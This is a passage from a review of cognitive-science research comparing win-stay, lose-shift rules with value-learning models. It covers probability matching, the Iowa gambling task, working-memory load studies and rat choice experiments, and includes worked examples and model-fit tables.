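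Noise in win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) can lower the share of trials on which a chooser predicts the more likely event, but cannot raise it. Suppose option 1 is the more likely event, with probability p1, and the chooser stays after a win with probability w and shifts after a loss with probability s. It then leaves option 1 on a fraction p1(1 − w) + (1 − p1)s of visits, and the corresponding expression holds for option 2. If w = 1, s cancels out and the share still matches p1, however rarely the chooser shifts after a loss, provided it sometimes does. If w is below 1, the share falls below p1. No fixed pair of w and s can make a chooser predict a 70% event on more than 70% of trials in the long run, so anyone who does so consistently is using some other process.

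Several other processes also produce matching or something close to it. In *expectation matching*, a person knows that an event happens about seven times in ten and spreads their guesses accordingly, regardless of the last outcome. A person might also rely on a small sample of recent outcomes. Someone who always predicts whichever event occurred more often in the last three trials will choose a 70% event on 78.4% of trials, and strict WSLS is the same policy with a sample of one. The overall share of guesses is therefore weak evidence of which process a person used.

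### How many people follow the rule?

Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008), in *The smart potential behind probability matching*, argued that matchers are a mixed group. In two experiments, they found that some matchers followed WSLS, and in one experiment these were people with low working memory capacity. Other matchers seemed to be looking for patterns in the random sequence, and they were more likely to find a pattern when there was one. According to *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, Gaissmaier and Schooler classified more than 30% of participants in one experiment and more than 50% in the other as WSLS users.

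Pattern search probably does not fully explain the remaining probability matching. Koehler and James (2009), in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, found that people betting money kept matching even when they had no way to identify or exploit a pattern. Many of these matchers rated maximizing as the better strategy when asked to evaluate it, which suggests that they had not thought of it or had not compared the two strategies.

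The 2017 study *Exploration and recency* compared WSLS directly with value learning. Its 84 participants guessed 300 times whether a ball would appear on the left or the right, with chances of 70% and 30%. They chose the common side about half the time at first, but soon came to prefer it and chose it on 77% of the last 100 trials. That rate is too high for all of them to have been following WSLS with fixed w and s. The gradual rise also fits strict WSLS poorly, because strict WSLS reaches 70% on the second trial and stays there.

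On average, 65% of the late guesses repeated the previous outcome, as win-stay, lose-shift prescribes. Someone who ignored the last outcome and picked the common side 77% of the time would still repeat it on 0.77 × 0.7 + 0.23 × 0.3 = 61% of trials, so the last outcome accounts for only about four percentage points.

The researchers fitted three models. The first was a two-parameter value learner with a softmax. The second was a version of WSLS in which w and s change with experience, because fixed values had done worse. The third was a value learner that could also learn patterns. It keeps separate values for each recent history of k outcomes, so with k = 1 it learns what to predict after a left and what to predict after a right. They fitted each model to 77 people at a time and tested it on the other seven.

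| Model | Cross-validation score (lower is better) | Equivalent probability per guess |
|---|---|---|
| Value learning with patterns | 26,560 | 0.59 |
| Simple value learning | 27,310 | 0.58 |
| WSLS with changing w and s | 29,800 | 0.55 |

Both value models clearly beat WSLS, even though the simple one had two parameters per person and WSLS had four. The winning model's estimates suggest that 85% of people considered patterns based on one or two previous outcomes. The researchers concluded that at most about 15% could have been using WSLS, with an uncertainty range of 6% to 24%, well below Gaissmaier and Schooler's counts. This upper limit depends on the accuracy of the pattern-learning model. In simulations with as much noise as the participants showed, 300 guesses revealed little about any single person's k, so the estimate applies to the group and can't be used to identify which individuals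 used WSLS.

The researchers simulated the fitted model with one process removed at a time to find out why people fell short of maximizing. The full model chose the common side on 76% of the last 100 trials. Without pattern search the figure rose to 82%, without *recency* (giving more weight to recent outcomes) to 89%, and without *exploration* to 94%. On this analysis, people match mostly because they learn values but choose noisily and discount old evidence.

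Exploration is a loose name for the largest of these effects. In the model it means any choice that the other processes do not explain, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know why people made such choices. Exploring gives participants no extra information in this task, because they see the right answer whichever side they pick. Some of the apparent exploration could be expectation matching, or guesses at patterns too complicated for the model. The study also did not experimentally manipulate any of the processes. It provides stronger evidence against WSLS as a general account than for its explanation of what people do instead.

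### Expecting streaks

WSLS does better when outcomes come in streaks. Scheibehenne, Wilke and Todd, in *Expectations of clumpy resources influence predictions of sequential events*, tested whether people assume streaks by default. They gave 238 students two slot machines, each of which showed one of two equally common symbols. On each trial, the student picked a machine and predicted its next symbol. One machine was random, and the other was either streaky or alternating, with a correlation between successive symbols (r) of ±0.2, ±0.4 or ±0.6. The screen showed each machine's last 21 symbols, and the students knew that one machine had a flaw they could exploit.

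Strict WSLS always predicts that the last event will repeat, so on the patterned machine it is right with probability 0.5 + r/2. This is 70% when r is 0.4 and 30% when r is −0.4. When r is −0.4, the opposite rule (win-shift, lose-stay) would be right 70% of the time. On the random machine, every rule is right half the time.

After 42 practice trials, the students made 208 free choices between a random machine and one that was either streaky or alternating. Those with a streaky machine chose it on 70.1% of trials, and those with an alternating machine chose it on 47.3%. On average, students preferred the alternating machine only when the alternation was strong. When it was slight or moderate, they preferred the random machine, even though they could not beat chance there, and this preference grew with practice.

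Their predictions showed the same bias. They matched WSLS 70.3% of the time on the streaky machines and 60.8% on the random ones. On the slightly alternating machines, about 61% of predictions matched WSLS, although it was right only 40% of the time, and 38.9% matched the better rule. Scheibehenne and colleagues suggest that people expect streaks because food and other natural resources tend to come in clumps.

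These are percentages of predictions, not of people, and 61% is not far above the 50% expected by chance. The experiment is good evidence that people expect repetition, but the researchers didn't fit a value-learning model, so we can't tell from it whether a switching rule or a fast learning rate is responsible.

### Does a memory load increase or reduce it?

WSLS needs very little memory, so people might use it more when they have something else to think about. Two groups of researchers tested this and reported seemingly opposite results.

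Otto, Markman and Taylor (2010), in *More than One Kind of Probability Matching*, asked 160 students to predict whether a red or a green square would appear, with chances of 65% and 35%. Each student made 320 predictions and earned a cent for each correct one. While predicting, half of them also counted the high tones in a series of high and low tones and reported the total after every 40 trials. The two groups predicted equally accurately, and both mostly matched their predictions to the colors' chances of appearing.

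The researchers then fitted a running average of past outcomes to each person's predictions, using the average as the predicted chance of guessing green. This model is the delta rule with matching instead of a softmax. The students who only made predictions put more weight on the latest outcome than those who also counted tones. Counting tones therefore seemed to move people away from WSLS and towards averaging over more outcomes.

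A second comparison supported the same conclusion, but the effect was modest. The researchers compared a one-parameter WSLS model, in which w and s are equal, with a model that predicts green at a constant rate regardless of outcomes. The constant-rate model fitted better on average in both groups, though its advantage was smaller among students without the load. The average weights on the latest outcome were also below about 0.3 in both groups, whereas strict WSLS implies a weight of 1. The load reduced a moderate reliance on recent outcomes, which may or may not have come from WSLS.

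Ivan, Banks and colleagues (2018), in *Lose-Shift Responding in Humans Is Promoted by Increased Cognitive Load*, had people play a guessing game against a computer. The player chose one of two boxes, and the computer looked for patterns in the player's earlier choices and wins. If it found one, it put the reward in the box the player was less likely to choose. Otherwise it placed the reward at random, so the best policy was to be unpredictable. Eight people just played the game, and another eight counted down aloud from 999 in threes as they played.

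Without the counting, players stayed after wins and shifted after losses at close to chance rates. Counting increased shifting after losses by 30% to 40% but had no effect on staying after wins. A second version of the game, in which players guided a cartoon raccoon to one of two trees, gave the same result. Without counting, eleven children aged 5 to 9 also shifted after losses more than adults did. Children aged 11 to 13 did not differ significantly from adults.

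| | Otto and colleagues | Ivan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 111 | 16 in the first experiment |
| Outcomes | Fixed chances of 65% and 35% | Computer opponent that exploits patterns |
| Second task | Counting high tones silently | Counting down aloud in threes |
| Measure | Weight on the latest outcome; fit of WSLS with w = s | Staying after wins and shifting after losses, separately |
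| Effect of load | Less weight on the latest outcome | More shifting after losses; no change after wins |

The results conflict less than they first appear to. Ivan and colleagues found that load changed only the lose-shift half of WSLS. The WSLS model that Otto and colleagues fitted has a single parameter for both halves, so it could not have detected a change in only one.

People without a load also behaved differently in the two experiments. In the prediction task, those who rated WSLS more highly as a strategy made choices that fit it better (a correlation of 0.35), so some may have been following it on purpose. This correlation disappeared among the students who counted tones. In the game against the computer, people without a load chose almost at random, which takes effort. Load could therefore disrupt a deliberate rule in the prediction task, while in the game it could release an automatic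 tendency that people normally hold back.

Ivan and colleagues favour this second idea. They propose that lose-shift is a reflex that depends on sensorimotor parts of the brain, as their earlier work on rats suggested, and that the prefrontal cortex normally suppresses it. In another experiment, 12 people who were all counting waited 1, 6.5 or 12 seconds between trials. After longer waits, they shifted less often following a loss but stayed just as often following a win. A memory that fades within seconds fits a reflex better than a deliberate strategy. The researchers also accept that a simpler explanation is possible, in which load shortens memory so that the last trial counts for more. This would be a higher learning rate, the opposite of what Otto and colleagues found, and it would not explain why only the response to losses changed.

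The near-random behaviour of the eight players without a load may not mean that they lacked the tendency to shift after losses. *Cannabis use is associated with sexually dimorphic changes in executive control* reports that in a similar game against a computer, people shifted after losses more often than chance for several hundred trials before they learned to stop. If that is typical, adults without a load also have the tendency and need time to suppress it.

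The choice of whom to analyse may also explain part of the conflict. Otto and colleagues excluded people whose predictions did not differ significantly from an even split, which removed 26 students from the group with the load but only 12 from the other. This criterion can exclude people who follow WSLS inconsistently. Someone who follows the rule on 65% of trials, after both wins and losses, predicts the 65% event only 54.5% of the time, which is not significantly different from half in 320 trials. Someone who stays after half of wins and shifts after 70% of losses, roughly the pattern that Ivan and colleagues report under load, predicts it about 52.5% of the time. The analysis could therefore have removed the people in whom the load had increased shifting after losses. It may also have removed people who were guessing because they were busy counting, and the published averages are not enough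 to tell the two groups apart.

Another proposal is that two parts of working memory affect choice differently. In *Role of Working Memory on Strategy Use in the Probability Learning Task*, Luthra and Todd (2019) call these *storage*, which holds recent outcomes, and *processing*, which directs attention and can override an automatic response. They expected people with little storage to rely more on recent outcomes, and people with strong processing to switch to maximizing sooner. They gave 123 students four memory tests and a light-bulb prediction task, and fitted a value-learning model in which a person may switch to maximizing at some trial.

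This model described 85 of the students better than a constant rate of guessing did. Among them, higher scores on one of the two processing tests went with an earlier switch (a correlation of −0.24). The correlation for the other processing test was in the same direction but not significant, and the strongest storage result wasn't significant either. Only one of the eight correlations met the usual 5% threshold, so this is weak evidence for two separate effects. The distinction between storage and processing also doesn't predict the conflicting results by itself, since counting tones and counting backwards both require people to remember a number and update it.

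The most direct test would be to use both kinds of counting in both tasks, estimate w and s separately, and keep the near-even guessers in the analysis. Until someone does this, the safest reading is that load changes how people respond to the last outcome, and that the direction of the change depends on how they would respond without load. Load may have other effects in tasks where a choice also has delayed negative consequences.

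### Do stated probabilities move in steps?

A guess shows which event a person expects but not how probable they think it is, so some researchers ask people to state the probability itself. In *The Perception of Probability* (2014), C. R. Gallistel and colleagues had participants watch coloured rings come out of a box one at a time and use a slider to show what proportion of the rings in the box they thought were of one colour. The hidden proportion changed during the session. People tracked it quite accurately, but they left the slider alone for many trials and then moved it by a small or large step. Gallistel and colleagues argued that models that update after every trial cannot produce this pattern, and that people instead keep one hypothesis about the box until the evidence against it is strong enough.

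This discreteness differs from that of win-stay, lose-shift, which does not estimate a probability. But if the claim is right, it is evidence against the delta rule as an account of how beliefs change.

In the 2014 experiment the hidden proportion changed in steps, so the steps in people's answers may have followed it. Matthew Ricci and Gallistel removed this problem in 2017 by varying the proportion smoothly, and still found steps, although the relevant condition had only four participants. Mattias Forsgren, Peter Juslin and Ronald van den Berg defended gradual learning in 2023 with a model that combines a delta rule and a *response threshold*. In their model, the internal estimate changes on every trial, but people don't always move the slider.

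Suppose the estimate and the slider both start at 0.50, the learning rate is 0.1, and the person moves the slider only when it differs from the estimate by more than 0.1. Three blue rings in a row raise the estimate to 0.55, 0.595 and 0.636. The slider stays at 0.50 for two trials and then jumps to 0.636, even though the estimate rose gradually.

Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024), in *Further perceptions of probability*, tested how far the steps depend on the set-up. In their second experiment, 60 people each made 2,000 estimates of a smoothly varying proportion. Only half were told that the contents of the box might change. To change an estimate, some had to drag the slider and then return to a button. For the others, the slider followed the mouse, so a change took almost no effort.

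| Information about changes | Effort to move the slider | Average trials between changes | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low | 7.9 | 0.284 |
| None | High | 39.6 | 0.314 |
| Told that the box might change | Low | 5.0 | 0.258 |
| Told that the box might change | High | 10.1 | 0.160 |

Only the last group resembled the four people in the 2017 study, who changed their estimate every 12.2 trials and had an average error of 0.156. The people in that study had also been told about the changes and had to drag the slider. The accurate, stepwise pattern is therefore real, but it depends on the instructions and on how much effort answering takes.

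The effect of effort supports the response threshold, since a harder slider should not change what people believe about the box. But it doesn't show that the underlying beliefs change gradually. Even with the easy slider, people waited several trials between changes, and someone who tests hypotheses might also put off reporting a new one if that takes effort. The effect of the instructions is harder for a plain delta rule to explain, because the rule uses only the rings people have seen, not what else they know about the box. Afterwards, about 35 of the 60 participants could sketch how the proportion had risen and fallen, though not by how much or when. Forsgren and colleagues conclude that people track the outcomes trial by trial while also holding beliefs about how the box works, and that these beliefs affect both how fast they learn and how often they report a change.

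## People drawing from the four decks of the Iowa gambling task

In the *Iowa gambling task*, people gain and lose different amounts of points, whereas every outcome in a guessing task is either right or wrong. Antoine Bechara and colleagues introduced the Iowa task in 1994 in a study of patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex. Psychologists have since used it widely to compare decision-making in clinical groups.

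### The four decks

The player draws one card at a time from any of four decks, typically 100 cards in all. Every card brings a gain, and some also bring a loss. The table shows the first ten cards of each deck.

| Deck | Gain on each card | Losses | Total | Cards with a net outcome of zero or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 150, 300, 200, 250 and 350 | −250 | 5 |
| B | 100 | 1,250 | −250 | 9 |
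| C | 50 | 50, five times | +250 | 10 |
| D | 50 | 250 | +250 | 9 |

Decks A and B pay more on every card but lose points overall, so the player has to learn to prefer C and D.

WSLS models of this task usually count a net outcome of zero or more as a win. By that definition, deck C has no losing card among its first ten, because its losses only cancel the gain. Decks B and D have one losing card each, and WSLS treats the two cards alike even though the net loss is 1,150 points in B and 200 in D.

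With four decks, a person who switches has three others to choose from. Under the noisy rule, each has the same probability of being chosen, (1 − w)/3 after a win and s/3 after a loss. Someone who picked decks at random would have w = 0.25 and s = 0.75.

### Two ways to value a deck

The *expectancy valence* model was for years the standard value-learning model of this task. It first turns each outcome into a utility,

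u = g × gain − (1 − g) × loss,

where g, between 0 and 1, is the weight on gains. The delta rule then updates the value of the chosen deck, with u in place of the reward, and a softmax over the four values gives the choice probabilities. On trial t the inverse temperature is (t/10)^c, so choices become more consistent over the session if c is positive.

*Prospect valence learning* takes its utility from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice. For a net outcome x,

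u = x^d if x is zero or more, and

u = −λ|x|^d if x is negative.

The exponent d, between 0 and 1, compresses large amounts, and a λ above 1 makes losses count for more than gains. The version that researchers most often compared with WSLS also replaces the delta rule with a *decay rule*:

new value of the chosen deck = m × old value + u;

new value of every other deck = m × old value.

Here m, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of each deck's value that carries over from one trial to the next. Under the delta rule, a deck's value changes only when the player draws from it. Under the decay rule, the values of decks the player doesn't choose shrink towards zero, while a deck that keeps paying gains value with every draw.

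### An even split between WSLS and value learning

In *Heterogeneity of strategy use in the Iowa gambling task*, Worthy, Hawthorne and Otto (2012) fitted noisy WSLS and both value models to the choices of 41 students, who each drew 100 cards for course credit. They also fitted a baseline model with a fixed probability of choosing each deck, whatever the outcomes, and compared the models by AIC.

| Model | Free parameters | Students it fitted best | Mean AIC advantage over baseline | Share of draws from A when simulated | Share of draws from B when simulated |
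|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSLS | 2 | 20 | 23.1 | 21% | 26% |
| Prospect valence | 4 | 17 | 24.3 | 17% | 29% |
| Expectancy valence | 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 26% | 22% |
| Baseline | 3 | 2 | 0 | | |
| Actual students | | | | 14% | 34% |

Win-stay, lose-shift and prospect valence learning fitted almost equally well on average, and each was the best-fitting model for nearly half the students. Expectancy valence, the only one of these models with a delta rule, fitted only slightly better than a baseline with no learning.

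Worthy and colleagues used cross-fitting to check whether WSLS had done well only because it can imitate a value learner. They simulated 1,000 records from each model, using the students' fitted parameters. Prospect valence learning fitted best for 88.0% of the records it had generated, and WSLS for 88.1% of its own. At that error rate, about two students in each group would be misclassified, and the totals would hardly change. This assumes that every student used one of the two processes throughout, and the researchers acknowledge that many may have combined them or changed strategy during the task.

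The name "win-stay" overstates how often the students stayed with a deck after a win. The average fitted probability of staying after a win (w) was 0.41, and that of shifting after a loss (s) was 0.89, so a typical student left a deck after 59% of wins. Students still stayed after wins and shifted after losses more often than they would have by choosing at random.

### Why WSLS cannot explain the liking for deck B

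The students drew from deck B more than from any other deck. When the fitted models generated their own choices in the task, prospect valence learning came closest to this pattern. WSLS showed a weaker preference for B over A, and expectancy valence preferred A.

The shortfall follows from the payoffs. Under WSLS, the chance of leaving a deck is

(share of wins) × (1 − w) + (share of losses) × s.

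With the average w and s and the first ten cards of each deck, the chance of leaving a deck after a draw is 0.74 for A, 0.62 for B and D, and 0.59 for C. If choosers who leave a deck pick one of the other three at random, the share of draws from each deck is inversely proportional to the chance of leaving it. The long-run shares are therefore about 22% for A, 26% for B, 27% for C and 26% for D, close to the simulated figures for A and B. Because B and D have the same number of losing cards, no values of w and s can make B more popular than D. Yet even the 20 students whom WSLS fitted best drew 33% of their cards from B and 26% from D. They must have been responding to something WSLS ignores, perhaps the larger gains in B.

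Prospect valence learning can explain a liking for B in two ways. At the average fitted values (d = 0.34, λ = 3.08 and m = 0.57), a gain of 100 has a utility of 4.8 and the net loss of 1,150 has a utility of −33.8. The utilities of B's ten cards therefore add up to about +9, even though the player loses 250 points on them. The decay rule also shrinks the loss's effect on B's value from −33.8 to −2.0 within five trials.

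Like the choice kernel that fitted well but could not reverse, WSLS can miss this preference and still predict individual choices well, because each prediction starts from the student's actual last choice. Suppose a student is equally likely to leave any deck, and moves to B 45% of the time when leaving another deck, where WSLS predicts 33%. This error lowers the log-likelihood of WSLS by about 0.03 per move, or less than 2 over 60 such moves. The error becomes large when WSLS has to generate the whole sequence. Over a long session, it draws 25% of cards from B, while the student draws 31%.

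Which model fit better also depended on how well the students played. WSLS fit better than prospect valence learning by an average of 3.7 AIC points among the half who drew more from the good decks, and worse by 6.2 among the other half. But students best fit by WSLS and those best fit by prospect valence learning did not differ significantly in how often they chose each deck, so the overall pattern of choices gives no independent evidence for two kinds of player.

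### How much of the value model is habit?

The decay rule makes a deck more attractive each time it pays, relative to decks the player has neglected, so its effect can look like a habit of repeating choices. In *Decomposing the roles of perseveration and expected value representation*, Worthy, Pang and Byrne (2013) separated habit from value in a new group of 35 students. They paired each of the two utility formulas with each of the two learning rules, and added a *value-plus-perseveration* model.

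| Model | Free parameters | Mean AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Expectancy valence utility, delta rule | 3 | 265.0 |
| Prospect valence utility, delta rule | 4 | 246.6 |
| Expectancy valence utility, decay rule | 3 | 232.9 |
| Prospect valence utility, decay rule | 4 | 233.9 |
| WSLS | 2 | 231.8 |
| Value plus perseveration | 8 | 211.8 |
| Baseline | 3 | 261.4 |

Replacing the delta rule with the decay rule improved the fit by 32 points with one utility formula and by 13 with the other. With the decay rule, the choice of utility formula hardly mattered. Much of the value models' success against WSLS therefore came from the decay rule, which also captures repetition.

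The new model gives each deck an expected value E, which follows the delta rule with prospect valence utilities, and a perseveration strength P. The softmax takes their weighted average,

V = ω × E + (1 − ω) × P.

On every trial, each deck's P shrinks to a fraction k of its old value. The chosen deck's P then changes by ε₁ if the net outcome was zero or more, and by ε₂ if it was negative.

This term depends on outcomes, unlike ordinary perseveration. If ε₁ is positive and ε₂ is negative, it favours staying after a win and shifting after a loss. With k = 0 and ω = 0, only the last outcome matters and the model becomes noisy WSLS. The model's better fit is therefore evidence that WSLS alone is incomplete, but not that people don't use it.

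The fitted parameters support a mixture of value and perseveration, with nearly equal weight on each (the average ω was 0.49). The average ε₁ was 0.01 and the average ε₂ was −0.31, which suggests that losses made people more likely to switch decks but wins did little to make them stay. The parameters varied widely between students, and many estimates lay at the edges of the permitted range.

The combined model also passed tests that did not depend on the likelihood. The students changed decks on about 62 of the 100 trials, and the model did so on 61.75 in simulation. Delta-rule models changed decks too often and decay-rule models too rarely. Separating habit from value also made the value part of the model more informative. Its estimates of λ, the weight on losses, correlated with how well students played (0.60), while those from prospect valence learning with decay did not (0.05).

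The combined model's better fit is less certain than the AIC scores suggest. It has six more parameters than WSLS, and its lead shrinks from 20 points on AIC to about 4 on BIC. Its AIC score corresponds to a typical probability of 0.38 for each choice the students made, compared with 0.32 for WSLS and 0.25 for random choice.

Predicting the same person's behaviour in another task would be a tougher test. *Validating the PVL-Delta model for the Iowa gambling task* (2013) reviews studies in which value-learning parameters fitted in one task helped to predict performance in another. Worthy, Hawthorne and Otto left that test of WSLS to future work. Later clinical studies often omitted WSLS. *Decision-making in stimulant and opiate addicts in protracted abstinence* (2014) compared value plus perseveration with two versions of prospect valence learning, one for each learning rule. *Differences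 in Learning and Persistency Characterizing Behavior in Chronic Pain* (2022) compared the same three models and a newer value model. Neither study could show whether WSLS would have described some of its participants better.

### When a win means doing better than last time

When every payoff is positive, a threshold of zero cannot separate wins from losses, so some researchers use the relative definition, in which a win is any payoff at least as high as the last. The two definitions can differ in the Iowa task. If a player draws 100 from deck B and then 50 from deck C, both draws are wins under the zero threshold, but the second is a loss under the relative definition.

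Darrell Worthy, Ross Otto and Todd Maddox studied WSLS in *Working-memory load and temporal myopia in dynamic decision making* (2012). Participants chose between two options whose rewards depended on their earlier choices. The *decreasing option* always gave a larger immediate reward than the *increasing option*, but choosing it lowered the later rewards of both options, while choosing the increasing option raised them.

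Suppose the increasing option gives 30 + 5n points and the decreasing option gives 50 + 5n, where n is how many of the last ten choices went to the increasing option. Always choosing the decreasing option eventually earns 50 points a trial, while always choosing the increasing option earns 80. If each past choice of the increasing option adds only 1 point instead of 5, the decreasing option is better in the long run, earning 50 points a trial compared with 40. The experiments included both kinds of task.

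Some participants also did a second task that occupied working memory. They chose the decreasing option more often than people without the second task, which helped them when that option was better in the long run and hurt them when it was worse. Win-stay, lose-shift was most often the best-fitting model for people without the second task, and a softmax model with running averages of reward was most often the best for people with it.

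The relative definition of a win may help explain the link between WSLS and the increasing option. In the example, repeatedly choosing that option raises the reward, so each trial counts as a win, while repeatedly choosing the decreasing option lowers it, so each trial counts as a loss. A learner who keeps a separate average for each option can miss these trends and mainly notice that the decreasing option pays 20 points more. The effect of load matches what Otto and colleagues found in a guessing task but is the opposite of the increase in lose-shift that Ivan and colleagues reported. Otto worked on both of the studies that agree, so they are not fully independent.

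*How the threat of losses makes people explore more* (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2016) used the relative definition for 198 people choosing between a sure payoff and a risky one. Each person made 100 choices in each of 12 problems. WSLS had an average BIC of 723, compared with 1,195 for the best value model, and both models had four parameters. WSLS also reproduced people's greater tendency to switch when the payoffs were losses, but the loss-averse value models did not.

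Part of this gap may come from repetition. By the end of a problem, people switched on only about 10% of trials. If someone switches at that rate over 1,200 choices, a one-parameter rule that repeats the last choice and ignores outcomes gets a BIC of about 787. That is much closer to the WSLS score than to the value models' scores, and none of the value models had a perseveration term.

The winning version of WSLS also had more memory than the ordinary one, because its w and s changed with experience. After a win,

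new w = w + θ₁(1 − w) and new s = (1 − θ₂)s.

After a loss,

new w = (1 − θ₁)w and new s = s + θ₂(1 − s).

These are delta rules applied to the strategy. With the average fitted values (w = 0.58, s = 0.63, θ₁ = 0.25 and θ₂ = 0.21), the chance of shifting after a loss is 0.71 if the loss comes first, but 0.46 if it follows three wins. A chooser of this kind therefore responds to earlier outcomes, even though it keeps no value for either option. The same kind of model succeeded here but did worse than value learning in the guessing task of *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*.

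### Using both processes at once

Worthy and Maddox (2014), in *A Comparison Model of Reinforcement-Learning and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift Decision-Making Processes*, proposed that the same person uses both win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) and value learning. In their model, a WSLS process turns the last two outcomes into a probability of staying or switching, a value process compares what the options are worth, and the chooser weighs the two results against each other. They adapted learning equations from the psychologist William Estes to improve the WSLS part. Across data from three experiments, the extended WSLS and value models fit people's choices better, and the fits supported a mixture of both processes.

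The simplest way to weigh two such results is to average their probabilities:

P(choice) = q × P(choice under WSLS) + (1 − q) × P(choice under value learning).

Suppose someone has just lost on an option that has usually paid well. WSLS gives a 0.2 chance of staying and the value process gives 0.9. With q = 0.5, the person stays with probability 0.55.

Averaging the probabilities differs from the value-plus-perseveration model, which combines the two influences before the softmax. In that model, a large enough value difference can make staying almost certain despite a recent loss. With averaging at q = 0.5, the chance of staying in the example can never exceed 0.6, however good the option's record. A researcher could therefore distinguish the two models by comparing how often people stay after a single loss on options with very different records.

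A good fit for the average does not show that people weigh the two processes on every trial. Someone who randomly follows WSLS on half the trials and learned values on the rest has the same choice probabilities as someone who weighs them equally on every trial. Someone who uses one rule for the first half of a session and the other for the second may also seem to weigh them equally if the model keeps the weight q constant.

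### Learning differently from gains and losses

Like noisy WSLS, *asymmetric* value learning has separate parameters for good and bad outcomes. If δ is the prediction error, then

new value = old value + α₊ × δ when δ is positive, and

new value = old value + α₋ × δ otherwise.

Suppose an action has a value of 0.3 and the player then loses 0.5. With a single learning rate of 0.3, the value falls to 0.06. With α₋ = 0.05, it falls only to 0.26, so the player has little reason to switch.

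*Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning Explains Human Choice Patterns in Decision-making Under Risk* compared this model with WSLS and three other value models. In the experiment, 47 people each played 270 trials of a card game. On each trial, they saw their own card, numbered from 1 to 9, and guessed whether it was higher or lower than an opponent's hidden card. A correct guess won a hypothetical 50 cents and a wrong one lost the same amount. The cards came from three kinds of deck, one with all numbers equally common, one with mostly low numbers and one with mostly high numbers.

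The asymmetric model had the best AIC and BIC scores, and WSLS had the worst. The researchers then dropped WSLS and compared how closely the remaining models followed each person's earnings. The asymmetric model came closest for 31 people, a symmetric softmax model for 10, and the other two models for a combined 6.

This was a weak test of win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), because the version tested ignored the card on the table. If someone won by guessing "higher" with an 8 and then received a 2, the rule favoured guessing "higher" again. The value models kept a separate value for every combination of card, deck and guess, 54 in all. A fairer rival would have repeated whatever guess last won with the same card and deck. Fitting WSLS to simulated data also recovered its parameters poorly, which is another reason not to conclude much from its defeat.

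The evidence for asymmetric over symmetric learning is stronger, because those models had the same information. But the estimates of α₋ were imprecise and often close to zero. The researchers note that an apparent failure to learn from losses can partly reflect perseveration, and none of their value models included a perseveration term. Players holding a 9 could also work out without feedback that it was the higher card, because the two cards never matched. The value models started with almost no preference and had to learn this by trial and error.

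## Rats that switch after a missed reward

Noisy WSLS has separate probabilities for staying after a win and shifting after a loss, but its name implies that they are parts of one rule. Experiments on rats suggest that separate brain processes produce the two behaviors, and that the tendency to shift fades within seconds of a missed reward.

### Two feeders and a computer opponent

In *The Memory Trace Supporting Lose-Shift Responding Decays Rapidly after Reward Omission*, Gruber and Thapa (2016) trained thirsty rats to choose between two feeders. A rat started each trial by poking its nose into a port between the feeders, then walked around a 13 cm barrier to one of them. Only one feeder held a drop of sugar water. As in the guessing game that Ivan and colleagues gave to people, a computer exploited any pattern it found in the rat's choices and rewards. The best policy was therefore to choose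 at random, which earned a reward on half of trials.

Of 115 rats, 98 completed enough trials for analysis, giving 44,898 trials. They won on 46.0% of trials. They shifted after 68.8% of losses but stayed after only 51.6% of wins, which is not significantly different from chance. These two rates add up to 1.20, more than the 1 expected if the rats ignored outcomes.

In one group of 19 rats, strict WSLS correctly predicted 60% of choices. Q-learning, a value-learning model built on the delta rule, predicted 52%, even though the researchers had fitted it to the same choices. This is weaker support for WSLS than it looks, because the win-stay half of the rule adds almost nothing to its accuracy. At the average rates for all 98 rats, WSLS would be right on 61% of trials, and a rule that always predicts a switch would be right on 59%.

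### A tendency that fades in seconds

The rats set their own pace, so the time between leaving a feeder and starting the next trial varied. The probability of shifting after a loss fell steadily with the logarithm of this interval and reached 50% within 7 seconds. The probability of staying after a win rose as the interval grew, peaked at about 8 seconds and then declined. Most individual rats showed both patterns.

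Gruber and Thapa then checked whether time itself mattered, since fast rats might be more sensitive to losses. They tested 19 rats with the 13 cm barrier and a 20 cm barrier on alternate days. The longer barrier raised the typical interval by about a quarter, and shifting after losses fell by the amount the original curve predicted. The rats ran just as fast and licked just as much in anticipation of a reward, so a change in motivation is unlikely to explain the drop.

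The delta rule does not predict this fading because it changes a value only when an outcome arrives. If a loss lowers a feeder's value from 0.5 to 0.4, the value is still 0.4 whether the rat chooses again after 2 seconds or after 7, so the softmax gives the same chance of shifting.

Adding forgetting to a value-learning model makes the values of both options shrink towards zero as the seconds pass. The difference between them shrinks too, so shifting after a loss fades towards chance. But forgetting at a single rate can't also explain why staying after a win became more common in the rats, since it should have faded over the same seconds.

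*Neural Basis of Proximal Influences on Choice* (Thapa, 2018), a doctoral thesis from the same laboratory, raises another possibility, that rats tend to switch feeders when they choose again quickly, whatever the last outcome was. At short intervals, this tendency would make rats shift more after losses and stay less after wins, and both effects would disappear as it faded. But it can't be the whole explanation. At about 8 seconds, rats no longer shifted after more than half of their losses, yet staying after wins was at its peak, so the outcome still affected their choices. The overall rates are also hard to compare because rats paused longer after wins, probably to drink.

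Experiments from another laboratory support the idea that a loss affects a rat's choices only briefly, but not the idea that a loss always makes a rat shift. In *Retention period differentially attenuates win–shift/lose–stay*, Reed (2017) trained 24 rats to follow either WSLS or the opposite rule, win-shift, lose-stay. On each trial, a rat pressed one lever, received food or nothing, and then chose between two levers after 1 or 5 seconds. The longer delay reduced accuracy more after losses than after wins.

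The largest drop was in lose-stay. If a rat automatically shifts after a loss and this tendency fades, waiting should make it easier to stay, not harder. The earlier *Win-stay and win-shift lever-press strategies* (Reed, 2016) also found that rats learned lose-stay faster than win-stay or win-shift. A fading memory of the loss explains these results better than an automatic shift does. However, Reed's rats had long training in what to do after a loss, which may have overridden a tendency that untrained rats would show.

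### Does a second loss add to the first?

In a value-learning model, a second loss at a feeder lowers its value further, so the rat should be more likely to leave than after one loss. A second win should likewise make it more likely to stay. Gruber and Thapa tested both predictions within each rat, using a version of the history test described earlier:

1. They measured how often the rat stayed after any win.
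2. They compared this with how often it stayed after winning, staying and winning again.
3. They measured how often the rat shifted after any loss.
4. They compared this with how often it shifted after losing, staying and losing again.

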